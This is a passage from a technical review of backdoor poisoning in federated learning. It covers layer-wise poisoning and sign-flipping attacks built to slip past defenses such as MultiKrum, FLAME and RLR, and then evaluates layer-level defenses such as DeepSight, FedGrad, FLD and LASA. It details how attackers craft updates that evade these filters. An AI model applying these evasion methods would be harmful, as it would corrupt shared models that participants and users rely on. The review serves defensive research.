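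They could also choose where to put a backdoor. In 11 models, they let the poisoned examples change only certain components of the adapter. Removing those components always removed the backdoor, and in every model a subset of them could reproduce it. Their search sometimes found other sets that worked equally well, including some with components outside the chosen ones. In other models, they attached the adapter to a single layer, about three quarters of the way through the network, and the backdoor still succeeded on at least 94% of test prompts.

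Layer Substitution Analysis shows which layers carry a backdoor when the attacker trains the whole model. An attacker who controls its own training could train only chosen layers instead, and may be able to place the backdoor elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this. The non-critical layers in their comparison came from a poisoned model in which the attacker had trained every layer.

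## The layer-wise poisoning attack tested against whole-update defenses (2023 and 2024)

An attacker who knows which layers carry a backdoor needs to poison only those layers. Zhuang and colleagues based their *layer-wise poisoning* attack on this idea. The malicious client takes only the critical layers from a poisoned model and fills the rest of its update with values that resemble an honest client's. The researchers tested the attack against seven defenses, most of which evaluate each client's update as a whole.

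### How the attacker assembles the update

A malicious client that the server has selected first runs Layer Substitution Analysis, which gives it a clean model, a poisoned model and a list of critical layers. It could simply copy the poisoned critical layers into its own clean model. But that clean model reflects a single client's data, so it already lies some distance from everyone else's. The attacker therefore averages the clean models of all $M$ clients under its control:

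$$\bar w = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_{\text{clean},k} .$$

For each layer $l$, the malicious client then sends

$$\tilde w^{(l)} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, w_{\text{poisoned}}^{(l)} + \max(0,\,1-\lambda)\,\bar w^{(l)} & \text{if } l \text{ is critical,} \\[4pt] \bar w^{(l)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The strength of the poison is set by $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the critical layers come entirely from the poisoned model. Below 1, the attacker mixes them with the average, and above 1, the attacker scales them up, much as in model replacement. Zhuang and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ for ResNet18 and VGG19 but $\lambda=0.5$ for the small CNN. The CNN's only critical layer holds about 98% of its parameters, and both MultiKrum and FLAME detected the attack at $\lambda=1$.

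Averaging gives the attacker the spare distance that El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited in 2018. If honest noise is independent, an average of ten clean models has a squared distance of about $1.1\,ds^2$ from an honest update. That leaves about $0.9\,ds^2$ for the backdoor, slightly less than the $ds^2$ available at the exact honest average.

Before sending the model, the attacker tests it against a local copy of the defense, using its own clean models in place of the honest clients' models. If the filter rejects the model, the attacker removes a layer from the critical set, puts the average back in its place and tries again. It uses trial and error because filters such as FLAME rely on clustering, which provides no gradient to train against. Each removal brings the update closer to the honest ones but weakens the backdoor somewhat. The earlier tests with inaccurate lists of layers suggest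 that the backdoor can still work after losing several layers.

This simulation depends on the attacker's data resembling the honest clients' data. It also makes the attack adaptive, since the attacker has to assume a particular kind of defense. When the server has no filter, Zhuang and colleagues let the attacker assume a strict one, so the attacker accepts unnecessary limits.

### Results under MultiKrum and FLAME

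The main experiments used 100 clients and ran for 200 rounds. Ten clients took part in each round, and exactly one of them was malicious. ResNet18 and VGG19 classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the small CNN classified Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. To make the data non-IID, Zhuang and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups, one per class. Half of each class's images went to its own group, and the other nine groups shared the rest equally.

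The plain attack in the table is BadNets, with a 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The success rates are averages, and all results are for non-IID data.

| Network | Filter | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Success, plain attack | Success, layer-wise attack | Main-task accuracy, plain → layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | MultiKrum | 93.0% | 34.1% | 4.0% | 90.1% | 74.5% → 72.3% |
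| ResNet18 | FLAME | 93.0% | 59.4% | 7.2% | 90.2% | 76.0% → 71.5% |
| VGG19 | MultiKrum | 91.0% | 34.3% | 7.8% | 75.9% | 58.9% → 69.3% |
| VGG19 | FLAME | 93.0% | 59.4% | 7.8% | 60.7% | 62.9% → 56.9% |
| Small CNN | MultiKrum | 78.1% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 74.9% | 87.3% → 87.6% |
| Small CNN | FLAME | 100% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 74.9% | 87.8% → 87.1% |

*The acceptance rates are those under the layer-wise attack.*

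Both filters accepted the malicious client far more often than the honest ones. When the malicious update took one of MultiKrum's four places, the nine honest clients shared the other three, an acceptance rate of 33.3%. FLAME must keep a majority, which is at least six of the ten updates. If it kept the malicious update and five of the nine honest ones, the honest acceptance rate would be 55.6%, close to the rates in the table. FLAME was therefore keeping few updates beyond its minimum, and the malicious one was nearly always among them. This result is expected from the geometry when a client sends something close to an average.

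The attack's success rate also varied from round to round. With VGG19 under FLAME, it averaged 61%, but its highest in any round was 89%. The damage would therefore depend partly on which round's model the server deployed.

The layer-wise attack usually did better with IID data than with non-IID data. With VGG19, its average success rose from 76% to 94% under MultiKrum and from 61% to 83% under FLAME. MultiKrum also accepted more of the malicious VGG19 updates (99.5%, up from 91%), as did FLAME (100%, up from 93%). IID data make the attacker's clean models a better guide to other clients' models, although they also make honest updates more alike, which should leave an attacker less room.

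The layer-wise attack's effect on main-task accuracy is harder to judge. Under FLAME, accuracy was about five points lower with this attack than with the plain attack for ResNet18, and six points lower for VGG19. FLAME had rejected most of the plain attacker's updates, so this is nearly a comparison with an unattacked model. But Foroughi and colleagues, using much the same setup, measured 71.1% for ResNet18 under FLAME with no attack, about what Zhuang and colleagues report with the layer-wise attack. Differences between runs may therefore be as large as the accuracy loss caused by the attack.

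For VGG19 under MultiKrum, accuracy was ten points higher with the layer-wise attack, possibly because most layers of the malicious update were averages of several clients' clean models. These averages contain less noise than a single client's update, and MultiKrum was combining only four updates.

### What gets the update accepted and what makes the backdoor work

In the earlier comparison, FLAME also accepted nearly all the updates that poisoned random non-critical layers, but the backdoor almost never worked in VGG19 and worked only about half as often in ResNet18 as it did with critical layers. Changing only a few layers was enough to pass the filter, but how well the backdoor worked depended on which layers were changed. Zhuang and colleagues also compared equal numbers of poisoned critical and non-critical layers, from one to three in ResNet18 and from one to eight in VGG19, and the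 backdoor worked better with critical layers every time.

A further ablation removed the attack's two ways of imitating honest clients. It used ResNet18 and non-IID data:

| Average of clean models | Layers dropped after a simulated rejection | Malicious updates accepted | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Yes | No | 76.0% | 87.4% |
| No | Yes | 66.5% | 93.4% |
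| No | No | 51.8% | 87.6% |

Together, the two mechanisms raised the acceptance rate by 41 percentage points but the backdoor's success rate by only three. An attacker whose update is accepted every second round can evidently maintain a backdoor in this setup, because the next malicious update arrives before honest training has removed it. Halving the acceptance rate of malicious updates therefore probably would not halve the backdoor's success rate. The highest success rate came without averaging, though differences of a few points may be due to chance.

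*FedSurrogate*, a later paper on a defense that compares only selected layers, says uniform checks are weak because millions of clean parameters dilute the signal from the poisoned layers. This suggests checking layers separately, and Zhuang and colleagues tested one such defense themselves.

### Few changed parameters can still mean a large distance

An update that changes only a small part of the network can still fail a distance check. Zhuang and colleagues showed this with the Subnet Replacement Attack, which other researchers had designed for deployed models. It overwrites a narrow path of weights from the input to the output so that the path responds only to the trigger. In ResNet18, the attack changed 3% of the parameters.

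| Attack on ResNet18, IID data | Plain averaging | MultiKrum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet replacement | 97.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 95.4% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

The results on non-IID data were similar. Under plain averaging the subnet backdoor worked nearly every time, so its failure under the two filters came from detection. The reason is that a squared distance depends on the size of each change as well as the number of changes. Under the independent-noise assumption used earlier, an attacker who starts from the exact honest average and changes 3% of the coordinates can move each one by

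$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{0.03}} \approx 5.8\,s$$

before its update is further from the honest ones than they are from each other. The designers of subnet replacement set no such limit. They were not trying to hide from a server that compares updates, and the weights they overwrite can jump much further than one round of honest training would take them.

The layer-wise attack may well change more parameters than the subnet attack, since a single large convolutional layer in ResNet18 holds 21% of the network, seven times as much as the subnet. But the attacker gets the poisoned values by training from the current model, so each weight moves only a short way, and using the average in the other layers offsets the distance this adds.

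Another way to stay close is to penalise distance during training. Zhuang and colleagues adapted this idea from an earlier attack, 3DFed. The malicious client minimises

$$\beta \cdot L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + (1-\beta)\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert ,$$

where $L_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the loss on its poisoned data and $w_t$ is the global model it received. A smaller $\beta$ keeps the whole model closer to $w_t$. They tested this on ResNet18 with IID data:

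| Attack | Accepted by MultiKrum | Success under MultiKrum | Accepted by FLAME | Success under FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0% | 3.2% | 66.2% | 94.1% |
| Distance penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0% | 3.2% | 78.3% | 28.2% |
| Distance penalty, $\beta=0.001$ | 0% | 3.1% | 84.5% | 3.8% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 89.9% |

Under FLAME, strengthening the penalty got more of the penalised updates accepted but removed the backdoor. With the weakest penalty, the attack succeeded more often than layer-wise poisoning, so an attacker facing only FLAME does not need to choose layers. MultiKrum rejected the penalised updates at every strength, even when they contained almost no backdoor.

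Zhuang and colleagues don't explain this total rejection, but the penalty may be the cause. It pulls the malicious model towards $w_t$, the point where every client started the round, while honest clients move away from $w_t$ in a partly shared direction. A heavily penalised client stays near $w_t$ and can end up further from the honest updates than they are from one another. MultiKrum also keeps only four updates, so it can reject a client that isn't an extreme outlier. Layer-wise poisoning avoids this problem because its average moves with the honest clients.

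### Where the attack fails or gains little

Layer-wise poisoning had no clear advantage over the plain attack under FLTrust, which weights clients by the angle between their updates and the server's own. On non-IID data, its average success was 72% in ResNet18 and 65% in VGG19, compared with 76% and 67% for the plain attack. Standard deviations across the five runs were about 30 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues had strengthened FLTrust by giving the server 300 clean images instead of the 100 used in its original tests.

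The plain attack probably passed FLTrust because half of the malicious client's training images were clean, so its update could still point in broadly the same direction as the server's and receive a positive weight. The client also never enlarged its update, so FLTrust's rescaling step did not weaken the attack.

Layer-wise poisoning had mixed results against two further defenses on non-IID data. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates change inconsistently over time, and FLARE compares the models' internal representations of clean images. In ResNet18, the plain attack succeeded 5% of the time under FLDetector and 6% under FLARE, and layer-wise poisoning raised these rates to 87% and 54%. In VGG19, the plain attack reached about 95% under both defenses, and layer-wise poisoning did worse, at 87% and 70%. The diluted layer-wise attack also did worse in the small CNN when the server averaged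 the updates, succeeding 79% of the time, while the plain attack succeeded almost every time.

Flip tries to reconstruct the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, so it doesn't depend on detecting unusual updates. When Zhuang and colleagues told the defender the trigger's shape, Flip reduced the success of both the plain attack and layer-wise poisoning. Enlarging the poisoned layers fivefold restored the backdoor, although its success fluctuated as the model repeatedly unlearned and relearned it. Adding MultiKrum to Flip stopped an ordinary enlarged update but not an enlarged layer-wise one.

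The attack also needs malicious clients to take part often. With two malicious clients among the 100, one took part every fifth round, and the backdoor still worked under MultiKrum and FLAME. With only one, which took part every tenth round, the backdoor failed. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging with honest updates neutralised the backdoor between the client's appearances. A lone client has no other clean models to average, so it would also lose the main source of its spare distance. The attack is also unsuited to planting a backdoor in a single round, because that requires multiplying the update by a large factor. Zhuang and colleagues concede that strict distance checks would probably catch such an update.

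When the data was very uneven, with a group receiving 70% or 80% of its class's images instead of half, layer-wise poisoning failed against MultiKrum but still worked against FLAME. The failure is little evidence that the defense worked, because main-task accuracy had fallen below 40% and the model was learning neither task well.

On FEMNIST, whose handwritten characters differ naturally between writers, the layer-wise attack reached 91% success under FLAME, while the plain attack reached 1.5%. Main-task accuracy was 83.6% in both cases. However, Zhuang and colleagues combined 3,550 writers' devices into 100 clients, so each client held the handwriting of about 35 people. This makes the clients more alike than they would be in a real deployment with one person per phone.

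### Later runs of the same attack

Two later papers reran layer-wise poisoning as a baseline for their own attacks. *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same networks and defense settings as the original paper and shares two authors with it. The other paper is by a separate group, Foroughi and colleagues. The table gives the backdoor success rate on non-IID data.

| Network and filter | Zhuang and colleagues | *POLAR* | Foroughi and colleagues |
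|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, MultiKrum | 90.1% | 87.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet18, FLAME | 90.2% | 93.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG19, MultiKrum | 75.9% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| VGG19, FLAME | 60.7% | 59.6% | 92.5% |

In all three papers, the attack defeats both filters on ResNet18. The VGG19 results are much less consistent. Foroughi and colleagues label their figures as best-run results, while the other two columns are averages, so the difference may be partly due to reporting.

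Acceptance rates fell more than success rates. In *POLAR*, MultiKrum accepted 39% of the malicious VGG19 updates, compared with 91% in the original paper. It accepted 41% of updates from honest clients, so the malicious client blended in but no longer had an advantage. Foroughi and colleagues found that FLAME accepted the attack 57% of the time in ResNet18 and 65.5% in VGG19, compared with 93% for both in the original paper. Researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to tune an older one, which may explain some of the decline. Even so, the original paper's acceptance rates look like the upper end of what to expect.

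*POLAR* also reports that the success rate of layer-wise poisoning in ResNet18 under MultiKrum fell to about 80% when the malicious client took part only every second round.

### RLR and the sign-flipping variant

One of the seven defenses computes no distance at all. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed RLR, which appeared earlier as Robust LR. The server treats each update as a vote on every coordinate. For coordinate $k$, the server uses the learning rate

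$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i[k])\right| \ge \theta, \\[4pt] -\eta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and multiplies it by the average update in that coordinate. With ten clients and a threshold of $\theta=4$, a vote of seven to three is enough for a normal step. After a vote of six to four, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average.

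Ozdayi and colleagues reasoned that honest and malicious clients must disagree about at least some coordinates, since only the malicious ones want the backdoor. If the threshold exceeds the number of attackers, their votes alone can't reach it, and the server pushes the model away from the backdoor. On IID Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor succeeded every time under both plain averaging and the coordinate-wise median, but never under RLR. Main-task accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. More attackers require a higher threshold, which impairs honest training. With 40% of clients malicious, RLR still blocked the backdoor, but accuracy was 82.5%, ten points below plain averaging.

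The weakness is that honest clients often disagree too. Suppose honest training has no shared direction in some coordinate, so that all ten signs are like coin flips. The sum is then between −2 and 2, and the server reverses the coordinate, with probability

$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}+\binom{10}{5}+\binom{10}{6}}{2^{10}} = \frac{672}{1024} \approx 66\% .$$

Ozdayi and colleagues' convergence proof for RLR assumes a reversal probability below 25%. Zhuang and colleagues trained the small CNN on IID data with no attackers and found that RLR still reversed a substantial share of the model's coordinates.

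Their second attack, *layer-wise flipping*, exploits these reversals. The attacker prepares the critical layers as before, but sends the change with its sign reversed:

$$\tilde w^{(l)} = w_t^{(l)} - \left(w_{\text{poisoned}}^{(l)} - w_t^{(l)}\right) .$$

When the server reverses a coordinate, it restores the contribution the attacker intended. In the coin-flip case, the nine honest votes split five to four about 49% of the time, and the server then reverses the coordinate whichever way the attacker votes.

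Ozdayi and colleagues had tried a similar trick and found it ineffective. Their attacker negated its loss function during training, and the backdoor reached only 0.7% success on IID data and 3% on non-IID data. They argued that RLR does not single out the attacker's update for reversal, so negating it in advance does not help. But training on a negated loss makes the model steadily worse at both tasks, and it produced updates so large that the server had to clip them. Layer-wise flipping instead trains a working backdoor first and then reverses the resulting change, so the server can restore the backdoor.

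On non-IID data, the outcome depended on the network:

| Attack under RLR | Small CNN | ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.1% | 60.8% | 74.0% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 0.0% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Layer-wise flipping | 66.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

In the CNN, RLR stopped plain layer-wise poisoning completely, but flipping the signs of the malicious change defeated it. Zhuang and colleagues report that in the larger networks RLR failed to reverse the signs, so the flipped change stayed flipped and the backdoor never formed. That failure also left the server with little protection against the plain attack. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in *POLAR*, where the plain attack reached 60% under RLR in ResNet18 and 74% in VGG19. Ozdayi and colleagues had run their main tests of RLR on a five-layer network with about 1.2 million parameters, roughly a ninth the size of ResNet18.

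## The first checks on separate layers (2022 to 2024)

When a server checks a malicious update as a whole, the many ordinary layers hide the few poisoned ones. The server can avoid this by examining layers separately. Two early defenses focused on the output layer, whose update reveals a lot about the labels in a client's data, while others tested every layer.

### Reading labels from the output layer

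In a classifier, each row of the last weight matrix belongs to one class. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, worked out how a single training example changes these rows. Let $h_c$ be the $c$-th number that reaches the last layer and $p_r$ the probability that the model gives to class $r$. Let $y_r$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of the loss is

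$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{r,c}} = (p_r - y_r)\,h_c .$$

The factor $p_r - y_r$ is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class. Because the probabilities add up to one, the labelled class's factor is equal in magnitude to all the others combined. A client that trains on many triggered images, all labelled with the attacker's target, therefore changes the target's row much more than any other row.

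Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, had already built a defense on this effect. For each class $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes to the bias and weights in that row, which gives an "energy" $E_i$. It then computes each class's share of the squared energies:

$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_{h} |\Delta w_{i,h}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2} .$$

The server counts the classes whose share exceeds a threshold. With ten classes, the threshold is a tenth of the largest share, which corresponds to about 32% of the largest energy. If an honest client's energies range from 4 to 10, the cut-off is an energy of 3.2, so all ten classes count. A malicious client might have an energy of 20 for the target class, 7 for one other and at most 6 for the rest. Its cut-off is 6.3, so only two classes count. DeepSight labels a client suspicious if its count is below half the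 median. Enlarging the update doesn't change the count, because all the energies grow by the same factor.

An honest client whose photographs nearly all belong to one class would also have a low count. DeepSight therefore groups clients that seem to have similar data before it rejects any. It clusters them by their energy shares, by the angles between their output-layer bias updates, and by how their models respond to random inputs. To compare responses, the server feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the global model, and averages the ratio of their predicted probabilities for each class. DeepSight combines the clusterings and rejects a whole cluster if at least a third of its members are suspicious. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm and averages them.

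### How well DeepSight worked

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on word prediction and on a network that detects attacks on smart-home devices. In the second task, the backdoor made the network accept traffic from the Mirai malware. Under plain averaging, both backdoors succeeded every time. DeepSight stopped both completely, and every update it rejected was malicious. An early version of FLAME also stopped both backdoors, but only 20.4% of the updates it rejected in word prediction were malicious. Its majority rule would produce this figure if ten of 100 clients were malicious, because it would keep 51 updates and reject 49, including the ten malicious ones.

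DeepSight depends on both filtering and clipping. The next table gives the backdoor success rate after ten rounds, averaged over nine device types, when the attacker tried to hide several phases of Mirai's activity at once.

| Server's rule | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
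| Filtering only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A more complex backdoor needs more varied training data, so the filter misses it. But it is also harder to plant, and clipping weakens it further. The filter also missed every malicious update when the attacker poisoned only 5% of each malicious client's data, yet the backdoor still failed. Clipping may be less effective against a longer attack. The attackers in the Neurotoxin experiments planted their backdoors despite norm clipping, but they needed 40 rounds or more.

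An attacker who knows about DeepSight could avoid changing the output layer. Rieger and colleagues tried this on the smart-home network by freezing that layer and training the rest on 90% poisoned data. After as many as 100,000 passes over the data, the attacker's own model had not learned the backdoor. But this network had only two recurrent layers below the output. Zhuang and colleagues later found backdoors in ResNet18 and BERT whose critical layers don't include the last one. In such cases, an attacker could send a last layer that looks benign, and its energies would appear normal. DeepSight's random inputs might still expose the backdoor, since they pass through the whole model.

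### FedGrad and its rejected honest clients

FedGrad also examines the last layer, but it needs no test inputs. Its first filter subtracts the round's average last-layer weights from each client's and takes the cosine between this difference and the average gradient. It rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, then averages each client's score over the rounds that client has joined. The filter flags a client as suspicious if its averaged score exceeds the lower of 0.5 and the median. The idea is that early in training, malicious clients' updates resemble one another and lie close to the average, while updates from honest clients with non-IID data are scattered.

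After some rounds the server adds a second filter, because honest models grow more alike as training converges. It sums each row of the last layer's gradient, compares these sums between clients, and splits the clients into two groups. It then treats the group containing the client with the lowest Krum score as honest. This score uses the distance between entire models, so the last step again checks the whole update. Layer-wise poisoning is designed to get a low Krum score, and if an attacker got the lowest one, the server would treat the attacker's group as honest.

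A third step restores some clients. Each client receives 0.25 points for a round in which a filter flags it and 1 point for any other round. The server restores a client if its average exceeds 0.75, meaning the filters have flagged it in fewer than a third of its rounds.

Nguyen, Wong and colleagues tested FedGrad mainly against "edge-case" backdoors, which use rare but natural inputs instead of an added trigger. A quarter of all clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 71.4% with plain averaging, 12.8% with Krum and 5.1% with FedGrad. On EMNIST, it was 8.0% with FedGrad and 45.1% with RLR, the next best defense. FedGrad also worked against ordinary triggers, cutting DBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 5.8%, but it failed against Neurotoxin in a 2026 test.

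A separate test on CIFAR-10 measured the contribution of each part:

| Part of FedGrad | Backdoor success rate | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 48.2% | 95% | 36% |
| Second filter | 76.0% | 68% | 35% |
| Both filters | 3.0% | 100% | 43% |
| Both, with clients restored | 2.5% | 100% | 30% |

The first filter rejects many honest clients because its cut-off is never above the median, so it flags at least half the clients in every round. With ten clients, of whom 2.5 are malicious on average, catching 95% of the malicious ones means that about 2.6 of the five flagged clients are honest, or 35% of all honest clients. These rejections did little harm to FedGrad's accuracy in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, its best main-task accuracy during training was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for plain averaging. Overall accuracy doesn't show which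 clients the server rejected, though, and those with unusual data may lose the most.

### MultiKrum on every layer

Zhuang and colleagues tried a more general defense against their own attack by running MultiKrum separately on each layer. The server compares the ten clients' versions of the first layer and averages those closest to one another, then does the same for each later layer. The table compares this with ordinary MultiKrum under layer-wise poisoning.

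| Network and data | Backdoor success, whole update | Backdoor success, each layer | Main-task accuracy, whole → each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, IID | 95.2% | 87.3% | 78.2% → 75.8% |
| VGG19, IID | 94.4% | 94.8% | 80.3% → 80.2% |
| ResNet18, non-IID | 90.1% | 52.4% | 72.3% → 69.3% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 75.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% → 69.8% |

The layer-wise check made no real difference to VGG19 on IID data and helped most with ResNet18 on non-IID data, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time in every case. The comparison may understate what a layer-wise check can do. As Zhuang and colleagues describe it, the server keeps all but $f$ of the ten versions of each layer. If they left $f$ at 2, the server kept eight versions of each layer, whereas ordinary MultiKrum kept only four updates.

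They then measured the Krum distance of each critical layer in ResNet18 on IID data. The malicious client's last layer stood out clearly, but its critical convolutional layers were hardly further from the honest clients' layers than those were from each other. The server accepted these layers, which carried the backdoor into the global model. This agrees with their earlier finding that the attack can succeed even after losing many of its critical layers.

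The size of the layers may explain the difference. With equal honest noise in every coordinate, as in the earlier ResNet18 calculation, a poisoned change of fixed length is easier to see in a smaller layer:

| Where the change lies | Coordinates in the layer | Visibility in a layer check, relative to a whole-update check |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights | 5,120 | About 2,200 times as high |
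| One of the largest convolutional layers | 2.36 million | 4.7 times as high |

Here "visibility" is the squared length of the change divided by the squared distance between honest clients. The large convolutional layer makes up 21% of ResNet18, so checking it alone removes only 79% of the noise. An attacker who spreads a backdoor over several such layers can keep the change small in each.

### What happens when the server mixes layers

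MultiKrum applied to whole updates builds every layer of the new model from the same set of clients, but the layer-wise version may take the first layer from clients 1 to 8 and the second from clients 3 to 10. Each client trained its layers to work together, so layers taken from different sets of clients may not work together as well.

Taking different layers from different clients can produce a model that behaves unlike any client's model. For example, a network with two weights multiplies its input by $u$ in the first layer and by $v$ in the second. Client A returns $u=2$ and $v=1$, and client B returns $u=1$ and $v=2$, so both models double their input. Averaging the two models gives a multiplier of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, which is close to 2. But taking the first layer from A and the second from B gives 4, and the opposite choice gives 1.

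In federated learning, all clients start each round from the same weights, so their layers usually differ much less than in this example. The sets of clients chosen for different layers also overlap. In the MultiKrum test, main-task accuracy fell by two to three percentage points in ResNet18 and hardly changed in VGG19. Mixing layers may have caused some of the loss, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of admitting different updates.

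Mixing also lets the server accept only part of a client's update. An honest client with unusual data can still contribute to most layers even if the server drops one, but the dropped layer may be the one that matters most to that client. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, its update would probably differ most from the others in the output row for that disease. If the server drops the hospital's output layer, the global model may learn features of the disease without learning to predict its label. Partial acceptance also helps a malicious client, because the rest of its update still enters the average when the server drops its last layer.

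### False alarms add up

A server could instead reject a client's entire update whenever any layer looks wrong. This would have caught the malicious last layer in ResNet18, but it would also reject most honest clients. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of honest layers, and the server applies it to the 62 weight matrices and bias vectors in ResNet18. If the errors are independent, the probability that an honest client gets at least one flag is

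$$1 - 0.95^{62} \approx 96\% .$$

With nine honest clients in a round, between eight and nine would be rejected on average. Even a test that is wrong 1% of the time would flag 46% of honest clients. In practice, a client's layers are not independent, because unusual data affect many layers at once. This lowers the share of honest clients with at least one flag, but those with unusual data then get several flags.

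Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a rate of about 0.08% per layer. For normally distributed measurements, the cut-off would be about 3.35 standard deviations from the mean. If the test estimated the mean and standard deviation from the same ten clients it was checking, it could never flag anyone. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, so no value in a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from their mean, however extreme it is.

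*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defense, FLD, that rejects a client only if at least half its layers are flagged. FLD gives each client an outlier score in each layer, based on how closely its version of the layer connects to neighbouring versions. It flags scores more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) above or below the median score, where the MAD is the typical distance of scores from that median. Lin and colleagues chose medians because extreme values can shift a mean towards the attackers.

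If honest scores were normally distributed, three MADs would correspond to about two standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% per layer. An honest client would then be flagged in between two and three of 62 layers on average, far fewer than 31. On CIFAR-10, FLD reduced the success rate of DBA from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the success rates of Neurotoxin and *A Little Is Enough* from about 90% to zero. Main-task accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of its level in training without an attack.

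These attacks can change most of the network, so a rule that counts flagged layers suits them. Lin and colleagues did not test an attack confined to a few layers, and their rule seems badly suited to one. Zhuang and colleagues found that the number of critical layers in ResNet18 depended on the trigger, from 3 for the photo filter to 17 for the dynamic pattern, well short of the 31 flags that FLD requires. The attacker could even poison all 21 convolutional and output weight matrices, which hold 99.9% of the parameters, and stay below 31 flags, because the other 41 layers are small vectors that count just as much. FLD might still detect layer-wise poisoning because it also flags unusually low outlier scores, which the averaged clean layers in a malicious update could produce.

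Lowering the number of flags required to reject a client doesn't solve the problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest client gets about three flags on average. If the server rejected every client with four or more flags to catch an attacker with four visible layers, it would also reject 38% of honest clients.

Another difficulty is that measurements on small layers are noisy. The figures below show one standard deviation of the variation between honest clients, assuming independent noise centred on zero.

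| Layer of ResNet18 | Coordinates | Variation in the layer's norm | Variation in the share of positive entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output biases | 10 | 22% | 16 points |
| A small normalisation vector | 64 | 9% | 6 points |
| Output weights | 5,120 | 1% | 0.7 points |
| One of the largest convolutional layers | 2.36 million | 0.05% | 0.03 points |

A fixed limit on the norm, such as 5%, would flag most output biases from honest clients and almost no convolutional layers, so limits have to adapt to each layer.

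### LASA sets limits for each layer

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, express the limits in standard deviations, so that one setting serves every layer. Their defense, LASA, works as follows:

1. The server keeps the largest entries of each client's update, by default 70% of them, and sets the rest to zero.
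2. For each layer, it measures the norm of every client's version and the share of its non-zero entries that are positive. Xu and colleagues use this share as a measure of direction.
3. It converts both measurements into scores by subtracting the median across clients and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{median}(x)}{\sigma} .$$

4. It averages the versions of the layer for which both scores are within the limits, then moves to the next layer.

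For CIFAR-10, both limits were one standard deviation. If the measurements were independent and normally distributed, an honest layer would pass each test 68% of the time and both tests 47% of the time. An honest client would almost never pass in all 62 layers, but LASA filters each layer separately, so a client that fails in one layer can still contribute to the next. Without an attack, the defense lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 89.7% to 89.0%.

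Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation can let one extreme norm hide a smaller outlier, a problem that Lin and colleagues avoided by using the MAD. Suppose eight of ten clients send layers with the same norm, while the ninth client's norm is 100 units higher and the tenth's is 30 units higher. The ninth client's norm raises the standard deviation to 32, so the tenth client gets a score of 30/32, or 0.94, and passes. One attacker can therefore give up its own update to get another's accepted, as in the two-attacker strategy that Blanchard and colleagues described in 2017.

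LASA's measure of direction is also coarse, since it ignores which entries are positive. For example, a layer with the entries $(3, -1, 2, -4)$ has the same norm as the rearranged version $(-4, 2, -1, 3)$, and both are half positive, so LASA gives them identical scores. But the cosine between them is −0.93, so they point in nearly opposite directions. FLTrust and FLAME, which use angles, would distinguish the two if they compared this layer alone.

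Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared distance between LASA's output and the average honest update. Let $C^2$ limit the squared norm of honest updates and $M^2$ that of malicious ones, and let $V$ stand for the variation from random training batches and differing client data. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, the bound is

$$\kappa = 2c\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)\left(V + 2M^2 + 2C^2\right) + b\,C^2 ,$$

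where $c$ and $b$ limit the shares of an update's squared length that the first step keeps and removes. The proof assumes that at least $n/2-f$ clients pass the filter in every layer.

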